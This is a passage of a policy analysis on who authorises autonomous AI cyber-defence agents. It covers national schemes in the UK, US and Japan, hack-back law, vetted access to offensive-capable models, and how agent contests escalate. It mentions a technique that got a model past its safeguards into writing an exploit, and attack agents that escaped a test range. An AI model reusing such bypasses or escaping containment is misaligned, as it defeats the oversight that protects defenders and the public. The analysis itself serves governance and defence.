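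The design is federated, which means that organisations keep control of their own agents but the agents can identify and trust one another. If a hospital's agent discovered a new kind of intrusion, it could warn a water company's agent, which would then decide what to do within limits the water company had set. The hospital would have no power to isolate the water company's servers.

It is less clear who would command the national operations. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) and ITPro both describe agents that run them under the control of individual organisations. Computer Weekly reports that agents could run national operations on behalf of the UK, or work under the authority of individual organisations. Computer Weekly's account makes more sense, since no single hospital could authorise a national block, but it means that some agents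 would answer to the state. Computer Weekly adds that owners, government bodies or regulators could all set an agent's limits, and an agent would need a rule for whose limit prevails when they conflict.

Of the two national functions, scanning raises a smaller problem than blocking. The NCSC has scanned internet-facing systems in Britain since 2022, and owners can opt out. A scan also changes nothing on the machine if it works as intended. A block stops people from reaching a domain, which may belong to a legitimate business whose website criminals have taken over. The business would need to know who had blocked it, on what evidence and how to appeal, and the NCSC has not yet settled these points publicly.

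Central blocking also changes the pattern of mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 organisations each have an agent that decides separately whether to block a suspicious address, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of wrongly blocking an address its organisation needs. On average, 10 organisations lose access, and very rarely do more than 25. If one central system decides for everyone with the same 1 percent chance of error, the average is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance that no organisation loses access and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do.

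For hospitals that can send patients to each other, the second pattern is much worse. Federation prevents it only if the agents make their decisions independently. Agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake in response to a shared alert, even if different organisations formally control them. A central block does, however, protect small organisations that have no agent.

Cyber Shield is still mostly a plan. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of the agency's annual review, calls it a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, says the programme will run for five years, with the NCSC supplying the core platform and data while industry builds the defensive tools. In November, techUK was still asking how its members could take part. It is also unclear which ministry is responsible.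 The July reports name the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the NCSC's partner, while techUK names the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, perhaps because of a reorganisation.

Practitioners mostly like the idea but doubt that organisations are ready for it. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep defence from working at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on a national scanner's findings. Acting on them takes authority as well as resources, because a state-run scanner can find a hole in a company's network that only the company may close. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse pointed out that many breaches begin with weak passwords and bad settings, which an agent looking for technical flaws may not flag.

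Rik Ferguson of Forescout came closest to addressing who is responsible for a mistake. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, he calls the project "directionally right" but shares Chismon's worry that defenders could cause disruption themselves, especially in hospitals and industrial plants. He wants clear accountability for automated decisions and strong safeguards on responses.

The NCSC's July plan alone would not let it enter a private machine against the owner's wishes, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime. GCHQ can obtain a warrant to interfere with equipment under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, normally with the approval of both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. In urgent cases the commissioner reviews the warrant within three working days. Someone who suspects unlawful interference can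 complain to a special tribunal, but these operations are secret, so the owner may never find out. Cyber Shield's reliance on consent therefore protects owners more than the warrant system does.

The separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring new sectors under cyber regulation and let ministers direct regulated organisations when national security is at risk. Ministers could use these powers to make a reluctant owner act, although instructing a company is different from letting a government agent into its systems.

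### What the Super Intelligence Force can and can't do

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy led by Jay Clayton. "Super Intelligence" in its name just means artificial intelligence. Five days earlier, Trump had signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Defense Department and the government's personnel office.

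Trump did not say what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes, and Congress has passed no law giving it any. A president can tell agencies to coordinate their work, but neither he nor a charter can give them authority over private networks if Congress has not granted it. The Force therefore can't order a bank to install a defensive agent, and it can't approve the agent's actions or shut the agent down.

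The Force's first steps fit this reading. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, ending in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, relays a Bloomberg report that the members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. They agreed to commission a study of AI risks, including those to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, from the president's science advisers. They also warned AI companies that delayed notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but any penalty would have to come from an agency that already has the power to impose one.

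The FTC, whose chairman helps to lead the Force, can take action against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Justice Department can prosecute. The department has also set up its own Super Intelligence task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as a way to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement and recommend priorities. The task force is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Both agencies can use these powers to punish misconduct after it happens, but the powers don't establish who may approve a containment action that affects three companies.

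Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it has in other industries. His example was the financial risk models that banks created in cooperation with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired. The comparison leaves out that those regulators can inspect and penalise firms under laws Congress passed, which gave banks a strong reason to cooperate. The Force would need Congress to give someone similar powers, and Clayton has said the Force will review current law and explore what Congress might do.

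According to Greig and Smalley, the senators who wrote to Clayton in November want an existing agency, CISA, to speed up the adoption of defensive AI tools at banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies. They also asked the Force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, CISA and the standards agency NIST.

CISA could do much of this by persuasion. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw, but it has no general power to order a private hospital to do so. If it finds a vulnerable machine on critical infrastructure and can't tell who owns it, it can subpoena the internet provider to find out and then warn the owner. A hospital that adopted a tool on CISA's advice would still be the deployer and would decide what the tool was allowed to do.

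The senators also raised the problem that AI agents increasingly access bank accounts, and several US banks have said they can't tell whether such an agent is rogue or is retrieving data for a customer. Faster adoption could make this worse. If a bank's defensive agent blocked every unfamiliar agent, it would cut off customers, but if it let them all in, it would admit thieves. The bank can't solve this alone, because proof of who sent an agent has to come from outside the bank. The NCSC's plan does at least require that agents be able to identify and trust each other.

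### Cleaning private machines under a warrant

With a judge's permission, the FBI can change software on a private computer without the consent of its owner, who may not know that it is infected. Both Clayton's task force and CISA lack this power.

In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of servers that ran Microsoft Exchange, an email program. They left a web shell on many of them, a small file that let them send commands to the server over the internet. Microsoft released patches in March, but these closed the original hole without removing the shells. Many owners removed the shells themselves, but hundreds from one early hacking group remained.

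The FBI asked a federal court in Houston for a warrant. It then connected to each of that group's remaining shells, copied the file as evidence and sent the server a command through the shell to delete it. The command gave the shell's exact location so that the server would delete nothing else. When the Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, it said that the FBI had not patched the servers or looked for other malware. An owner who did nothing further could be attacked again through the same vulnerability.

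The operation against PlugX, which the department announced in January 2025, was larger. PlugX is malware that a group working for the Chinese government used to control computers and steal files. French police and the French security company Sekoia had found that they could send infected computers a command, built into PlugX, that made the malware delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it did not affect the computers' normal functions or collect the contents of files. Between August 2024 and January 2025 it obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the US.

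These operations rely on a change to Rule 41 of the federal rules of criminal procedure that took effect in December 2016. Normally a judge can authorise searches only in their own district. Under the amended rule, a single judge can authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. The FBI must submit sworn evidence showing probable cause and make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant. Notice may come after the deletion. In the Exchange case, the FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to pass the message on to the others. In the PlugX case, it notified owners through their providers.

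The judge is independent but hears only one side. No owner is there to explain that a server runs an unusual program, and a judge can't easily test a technical claim that a command is harmless. The FBI reduced the risk of a mistake by asking only to delete a known file with a known command, and by testing the method beforehand.

An autonomous agent would make that assurance much harder to give. Suppose the FBI wanted to release an agent that entered infected machines, worked out what the intruder had done and chose how to remove it. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically the place to be searched and the things to be seized, and "whatever the agent considers malicious" would be unlikely to be specific enough. The application could include a narrow list of permitted actions, but the judge would still be approving a range of possible behaviour instead of one command,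 and the FBI could test only part of that range.

Courts may still be fast enough for machine-speed defence. The PlugX warrants took time to obtain, but each covered many computers and the deletion was quick. A judge can examine a narrow rule carefully and then let software apply it thousands of times. This works well for malware that investigators already understand, but is much less useful in the first three hours of an ARTEX intrusion, when nobody yet knows what should be deleted.

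An owner whose server stopped working afterwards would find it hard to get compensation. Rule 41 lets people ask the court to return property that the government took unlawfully, which doesn't help much if the owner lost a day's business. The owner could seek damages from the government, but the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over many decisions that involve official discretion.

### Japan's independent commission

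Japan has created a standing body for these decisions. In May 2025 its parliament passed two linked laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. The laws let specially designated police officers act against a machine involved in a cyber attack if leaving it alone could cause serious harm and the need to act is urgent. The officers may order whoever manages the machine to deal with it. They may also enter it remotely and neutralise it themselves, for example by deleting the attack program.

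Japan's prime minister can order the military, the Self-Defense Forces, to act alongside the police when important systems come under especially sophisticated and organised attack from abroad. Many of the machines involved will be in other countries, which raises separate questions of international law.

A commission oversees the use of these powers. The prime minister appoints its chair and four members with the Diet's consent. Police and military units must normally get the commission's approval before they neutralise a machine. If there is no time, they can act first and notify it afterwards. The commission then reviews what they did and can make recommendations, which may improve later operations but can't undo damage already done to a machine.

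The laws are taking effect in stages. The government set 1 October 2026 as the starting date for neutralisation, within the 18 months the Diet allowed. A related power, to collect technical communications data such as internet addresses from telecoms companies without their consent, must take effect by November 2027. It applies to traffic that enters, leaves or crosses Japan, and the commission must approve its use too.

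The data are meant to help the government identify attacking machines, but officials can disable machines before gaining full power to collect those data. They have other evidence, such as reports from victims and intelligence from allies. Still, the commission may have to judge some early cases on less evidence than the system's designers intended.

The exception for urgent cases matters more in the long run. If attacks move at machine speed, police can plausibly say in almost every case that there is no time to consult the commission first. Suppose they neutralise 100 machines in a year and use the urgent procedure for 90 of them. Even if everyone followed the law, the commission would have controlled 10 decisions beforehand and only commented on the rest. The share of urgent cases would therefore be one of the most useful figures for the commission to publish. Two months of operation is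 too short a period to judge how firmly it will use its powers.

The commission has an advantage over a court that sees an occasional warrant application, because it can build up technical expertise and compare one operation with the next. If police predict that a method will affect only the attacker's program but it crashes three servers, the commission can ask about that failure when they next want to use the method. But the commission may come to depend on the agencies it supervises for nearly all of its information.

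### How the arrangements compare

| | Cyber Shield (planned) | Super Intelligence Force and CISA | FBI clean-up | Japan's neutralisation powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises an action | Each owner; unclear for national blocks | Each owner; CISA can direct only civilian federal agencies | A federal judge | The commission, or officials first in urgent cases |
| On what evidence | Agents' findings and shared alerts; no public standard yet | Whatever the owner requires | Sworn evidence showing probable cause | Officials' case that serious harm could follow |
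| Is the owner told? | The owner controls its own agents; unclear for blocks | The owner runs the tool | The FBI must make reasonable efforts, often afterwards | Yes, if ordered to act; less certain if officials enter the machine |
| Who reviews it | Not settled | No dedicated reviewer | The court, if someone brings a challenge | The commission |
| What remedy exists | Not settled for wrongful blocks | Mainly contracts and lawsuits | A court motion or a claim for damages, with wide exceptions | A claim under general state liability law |

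Owners have the most control where they have agreed to take part, so Cyber Shield and the senators' proposal look better on the first point than on the rest. But relying on consent fails when the owner of an infected machine cannot be reached, does not understand the warning or ignores it. Hundreds of shells remained after weeks of public warnings about Exchange. If a system waits for every owner to agree, one careless owner can leave others exposed.

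The FBI's procedure is probably the best existing model for removing known malware from machines whose owners can't or won't act, because it has the clearest standard of evidence and an explicit duty to try to tell the owner. Japan's procedure is better suited to a live attack, as long as urgent action remains an exception.

Both models protect the owner of the infected machine better than they protect those who depend on it. If police disable a hacked server that also handles prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies, the pharmacies have no part in the decision and may not learn why the service failed. Neither a judge nor a commissioner can weigh that loss unless the officials seeking approval have looked for it. Requiring those officials to list in every application the services that the machine provides, and to explain how they checked, would be a modest improvement, though it would slow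 some operations down.

### Why companies may not hack back

A company whose files have been stolen may not want to wait for any of this. It might know which server holds them and have an agent that could break in, delete them and disable the attacker's tools. Using the agent this way is called hack-back, and it is generally illegal.

In the US, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It forbids anyone to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to damage one by knowingly sending it harmful code. The Act exempts authorised investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no exemption for victims. The British law that Cyber Shield would have to respect has a similar effect. A deployer whose defensive agent followed an intruder onto someone else's server could therefore be committing a crime, and blaming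 the agent's choice would be a risky legal defence.

Not everyone accepts that US law is so clear. In a 2012 debate, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued that victims may have authority to follow their own data, since the thief has no right to it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr replied that the legal question is who may authorise access to the computer, and owning a file on it doesn't make someone the computer's owner. Kerr's reading is stronger. It also fits the usual facts better, because the computer often belongs to another victim rather than to the thief.

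Congress set a similar limit in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act allowed companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other organisations' systems with written consent. It excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm the systems of anyone who has not consented. Federated defence can work within that limit because members can consent in advance, but the Act does not allow a defender to pursue an attacker into systems whose owners have not consented.

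Several proposals would change what defenders may legally do outside their own networks. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version passed. It would have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence against prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or watch how it worked, provided they first notified the FBI. The defence would not have covered destroying other people's data on that computer or recklessly causing injury or financial loss, and anyone the victims harmed could still have sued them.

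In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would let the president license private parties to act abroad against people involved in cybercrime. The name refers to letters of marque, the licences under which governments once let private ships attack enemy vessels. Licence holders would have to post a bond, which they would lose if they broke the terms. Congress has not passed the bill. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises incentives for companies to identify and disrupt hostile networks, but a strategy can't change the criminal law.

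The main argument for allowing some hack-back is that the police can't investigate every theft, and by the time they get a warrant the attacker may have moved the data. Large technology and security companies often know more about a criminal network than any government does. If attackers expected their victims to fight back, some might stop. Supporters of Graves's bill could also say it was fairly cautious, since much of what it allowed was watching and identifying attackers.

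The victim of an attack often doesn't know whose machine it is looking at. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies correctly identify the attacker's server 90 percent of the time. If agents made hacking back cheap and 5,000 companies each did it once a year, they would enter 500 wrong machines annually. Some of those machines would belong to hospitals or other victims, whose own defensive agents might treat the intrusion as an attack and retaliate. Attackers could also provoke such exchanges deliberately by routing their traffic through a rival's server.

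Hack-back can also spoil police work by destroying evidence or revealing to a gang that investigators are watching it. Graves's bill required defenders to notify the FBI but not to get its approval. Notice would help only if someone at the FBI had time to read it and the power to block the operation.

A legal alternative is for companies to ask a civil court for control of the domains that criminals use, as Microsoft has done many times. A judge rules on the request, there is a public record, and anyone harmed can identify the company responsible. The process can still go badly wrong, as it did in 2014, when a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a service used by many ordinary customers as well as some criminals. The court heard only from Microsoft before granting the order. Microsoft meant to filter out the malicious traffic and let the rest through,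 but legitimate customers lost service. No-IP said that millions of users were affected. Microsoft acknowledged a technical error and returned the domains within days.

If a well-resourced company with a court order can make that mistake, a licence for thousands of companies to act on their own judgement is hard to defend. The better reform would make lawful help faster, for example by keeping judges with technical advisers on call and creating a police unit that can act on a company's evidence within hours. The company could supply the server's address and a tested command, and the police would decide whether to send it.

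## Who decides which defenders may use models that can also attack?

A defensive agent needs a model that is good at finding flaws, and AI developers restrict access to their best ones. They vet applicants and reject some, so private companies largely decide which defenders get the best tools. In June 2026 the US government overrode one company's decisions, and American defenders lost access along with everyone else.

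### One skill, two uses

To fix a flaw, someone first has to find it and often has to write code that triggers it, to prove it is real. That code is also the beginning of an attack. Defenders and attackers differ in whose system they are examining and what they do next, and a model given only some source code and a request can't reliably determine either of these.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company handles this problem in Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen what users ask and what the model produces. They block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, as well as ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities, and many that are probably harmless. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so honest defenders often get weaker help.

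If the developer knows who is asking and what they are authorised to test, it can allow work that it would refuse a stranger. Because the model runs on the developer's servers or on a cloud partner's, the developer can also track use, enforce its policies and cut people off, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Gated access is therefore a form of oversight. Deployers may overlook that it also gives the developer power over their defensive agents. A hospital can write a careful autonomy envelope for its agent, but the agent will stop working if the developer withdraws the model and the hospital has no substitute.

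### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had declined to release generally. Csernatoni and Pawlak name Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. The *Financial Times* reported that Samsung and NATO were included, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

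In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says it looks for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. It estimates that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members must also meet Anthropic's security requirements, but the announcement does not list them. It also does not explain how Anthropic monitors members, what would make it remove one, or whether a rejected organisation can appeal.

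Anthropic has been more open about monitoring with Fable 5. It explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. It conceded that this reduces customers' goodwill. A hospital or bank may have good reasons not to leave its source code on a supplier's servers for a month.

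### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI lets defenders apply for access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red, which need separate approval.

Individuals seeking access from OpenAI need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check. Organisations describe their work and intended defensive tasks. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the factors the company weighs, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last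 factor probably favours a large security company over a small clinic.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, has tighter restrictions because the company rated it Critical for cyber, the highest level on its risk scale. Approved users of most Daybreak models get "reduced refusals", meaning the model turns down fewer security requests, but only Red users get them for Astra. In mid-November, OpenAI was working to extend them to Blue users and suggested they use less restricted models in the meantime.

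| Model | With Blue approval | With Red approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals, through the Blue setting for Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Not included | Available to all Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not included | Needs a further approval for the model |

OpenAI's systems can still block or slow an approved user's request, or send it to a different model. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber must connect from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved in advance. These controls make stolen access less useful, but they can also interrupt a defender during an incident, for example when an agent analysing an intruder's malware produces requests that look very much like an attacker's.

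OpenAI's terms in August limited access to authorised, defensive work by the customer's own staff. Customers could not share or resell access without written consent, and had to report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI could suspend or end access in its "sole discretion", without a refund. A separate tier for government work also excluded offensive operations, so a state agency could not use it to break into an attacker's server.

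An individual can also lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as removing their last security key. Someone who fails verification may get another attempt if the system offers one, but support staff can't overturn the result or explain it. Earlier this year, support staff told a user in the forum thread *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that the programme did not "support retries or appeals". The newer rule is an improvement, but it still doesn't let users appeal to a person who can change the decision.

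OpenAI's mistakes show why that matters. After correcting a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of success. It apologised and admitted the error. Withholding the details of a failed check is reasonable, since an impostor could use them to improve the next attempt. But a second person could review the case without revealing those details, and a defender under attack needs an answer within hours.

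OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the entry checks won't prevent all misuse. The checks are much better at verifying who someone is than at predicting what that person will do, and a criminal who takes over an approved company's account benefits from that company's reputation.

### How Washington overrode Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

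The letter forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. Export-control law treats access by a foreigner inside the US as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

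Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic first described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. If that is right, the dispute was over a request that defenders make every day. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

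Anthropic was defending its own product, but others can easily check its point by running the same test on models already on sale. The government published much less. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors would bypass Fable's safeguards. That worry is sensible for a model with hundreds of millions of potential users, but according to Anthropic's evidence, this bypass gave such actors nothing new.

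The restrictions ended in two steps. The first came on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, along with their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, but it was unclear how the government had chosen them. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list or reinstate the licence requirement. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners, also approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

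On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when other American and foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, so foreign defenders waited longer even though the licence requirement was gone. They presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, because the order covered only the two new models.

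Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement makes the public model less useful to defenders. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

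It also began drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

- how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown. But the companies writing it also sell the models it will be used to rate, so someone independent should at least help set the thresholds.

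The directive was also an unprecedented use of export-control law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), because it restricted who could use a model, whereas the law had governed transfers of technology. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to control attack tools. In 2013, countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added "intrusion software" to their lists. Researchers and companies complained that this would obstruct the routine sharing of vulnerabilities across borders. The US declined to adopt the original version, and the members later narrowed it.

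Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing advanced models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic was right to ask for this, because a government needs some way to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and self-regulation can't provide one. But when an order comes without reasons, defenders can't tell how long it will last or what would end it.

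### Does the head start reach the people who need it?

Anthropic argues that defenders should get access first because attackers will soon have similar models. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Defenders with early access can repair flaws before attackers find them. By June, Glasswing's first members had used their access to report more than 10,000 severe flaws.

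Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching what the models find. How much defenders gain therefore depends on how long their head start lasts.

Open-weight models shorten the time during which companies can control who uses a given capability. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and no company can check the users or cut them off. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones. That estimate was for general capability, so the lag on cyber tasks could be longer or shorter.

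Suppose a vendor needs one month to confirm a flaw and issue a patch, and a hospital takes three more to install it. If defenders get the model four months before attackers, the hospital can install patches in time only for flaws the vendor finds on the first day. With an eight-month head start, it can do so for flaws found in the first four months. In this example, cutting the hospital's delay from three months to one would help as much as keeping the model from attackers for two more months.

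For easier tasks, the head start may already be gone. In Anthropic's test, Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese family of open-weight models, found the same flaws as Fable 5. The attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose cheap models. Zhuo and colleagues add that gated models can leak or be copied, and that a little extra training can remove an open model's safeguards. Restricting access is therefore most useful for the few capabilities that only the newest models have.

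Another objection is that Glasswing almost necessarily leaves out small hospitals, because Anthropic looks for members whose failure could hurt millions of people. A small hospital still benefits when the maker of its operating system fixes a flaw, which is why Anthropic chose many vendors. But a vendor won't fix the hospital's own settings or a booking program that a contractor wrote for it ten years ago.

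Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers' agents will target these neglected systems. Skilled criminals used to concentrate on large targets because each attack took so much work. Suppose each attempt by an agent costs $2, one in 500 succeeds, and each success earns $5,000. An attempt then brings in $10 on average, so attacking small organisations is profitable even though nearly every attempt fails. An attacker who had to spend $100 of a person's time on each attempt would lose money. Selecting defenders by size makes sense for preventing one catastrophe, but it does much less to prevent thousands of small thefts.

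Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion, and Anthropic does not claim that this selection is sufficient. It plans to admit more members and to let many others use comparable capabilities for specific defensive tasks through a separate verification programme. Until then, banks that compete with JPMorganChase may reasonably question why it received access before them.

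Defenders outside the US have even less control. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial list from the *Financial Times* that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. It describes them as countries friendly to the US, and the 14 it names are all in Europe, North America, or Asia and the Pacific. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region either. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europe should depend less on American models, since the US government can change who has access on its own authority.

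Letting a government choose the defenders would not automatically make the selection fairer, as the unexplained list of 26 June shows. A better arrangement would have published criteria, places for small organisations or the firms that run their security, an outside reviewer for refusals, and a rule against cutting off a defender without notice unless there is evidence of misuse. Developers could meet these conditions without giving strangers an attack tool.

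### Keeping attack agents on the test range

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build offensive agents themselves, because tools that only look for known patterns are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold. They propose confining these agents to audited cyber ranges and using what they learn there to train agents that can only defend. The wider public would get only the defensive agents.

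This would let a small hospital benefit from attack skills without having to qualify for access to them. But an agent that can recognise a new flaw already gives an attacker much of what they need. If the developer published its weights, someone could also retrain it, a weakness that Zhuo and colleagues identify in other safeguards. A defensive-only agent would be safer if it ran on the developer's servers and delivered tested patches, though attackers can learn about the flaw from a patch. The range must also contain the agents inside it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had started out in a test.

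Happe and colleagues consider a related approach from biology, where researchers handle dangerous organisms under graded levels of containment. Before the makers of a new offensive model published anything, review boards would assess how easily others could misuse it. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself would stay in isolated test environments. They note that the comparison is limited because a biological laboratory is expensive, while almost anyone can afford to run an existing language model.

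Much of the material for AI-driven attacks is already public. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting a working system in which a language model carries out attacks. Of these, 21 (39 percent) had released their code, and another 6 printed the prompts that direct the attack. Only 4 withheld the system or restricted access for security reasons, and the remaining 23 did not mention whether the system was available.

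Researchers acknowledged in 57 percent of the papers that others could misuse their work, but they reported a concrete measure against misuse in only 15 percent. In 91 percent, they described how they had protected their own experiment, for instance by running the agent in a sandbox. In nine papers, they described bypassing a model's safeguards, but they didn't mention telling the model's developer in any of them.

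These figures come from what researchers wrote in their papers, so some researchers may have taken precautions they didn't report. Published code is only part of an attack agent because it needs a model to drive it, but old code can become more dangerous as models improve, even if nobody changes it. Happe and colleagues report that one published system, cochise, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 when it ran on newer models. Researchers acknowledged in only 2 of the 54 papers that better models would make misuse of their systems worse.

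Major security conferences have started to set ethics requirements and can reject papers that ignore them. They could ask researchers to show reviewers the full system but publish only the results and advice for defenders. That would slow the spread of new designs, but it would also make the work harder for other researchers to reproduce, and it wouldn't affect code already in circulation. The only remaining way to control those older systems is to control the models that drive them, which fails whenever an open-weight model is good enough to do the job.

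## Who can stop a contest once it is running?

Restricting access to models does not stop an attack that has already begun. By then an offensive agent and a defensive agent may be reacting to each other every few seconds, and each owner controls only one of them. To stop the exchange, someone has to notice it in time and have the power to halt at least one side.

### How an exchange widens

Suppose a criminal sends an offensive agent against a medical wholesaler, which has a defensive agent of its own.

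1. Probe: the offensive agent, running on a rented cloud server, tests the wholesaler's login page.
2. Block: the defensive agent blocks that server's address.
3. Reroute: the attack resumes from another address at the same cloud company.
4. Wider block: the defensive agent blocks 256 neighbouring addresses and, when the attempts continue, 65,536.
5. Loss of service: a chain of pharmacies runs its ordering system from one of those addresses and can no longer order medicines.

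Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, and the defensive agent may have stayed within its permissions throughout. Neither owner wanted to cut off the pharmacies. If each reaction takes 20 seconds, the sequence ends in under two minutes, possibly before an analyst has finished reading the first alert.

A contest can also continue without the attacker. The pharmacies' software will probably keep trying to reconnect, and the wholesaler's defensive agent may mistake thousands of attempts from a blocked range for a new wave of the attack. If the pharmacies have a defensive agent too, it might treat the wholesaler's silence as a sign of a break-in and cut the remaining connections between them.

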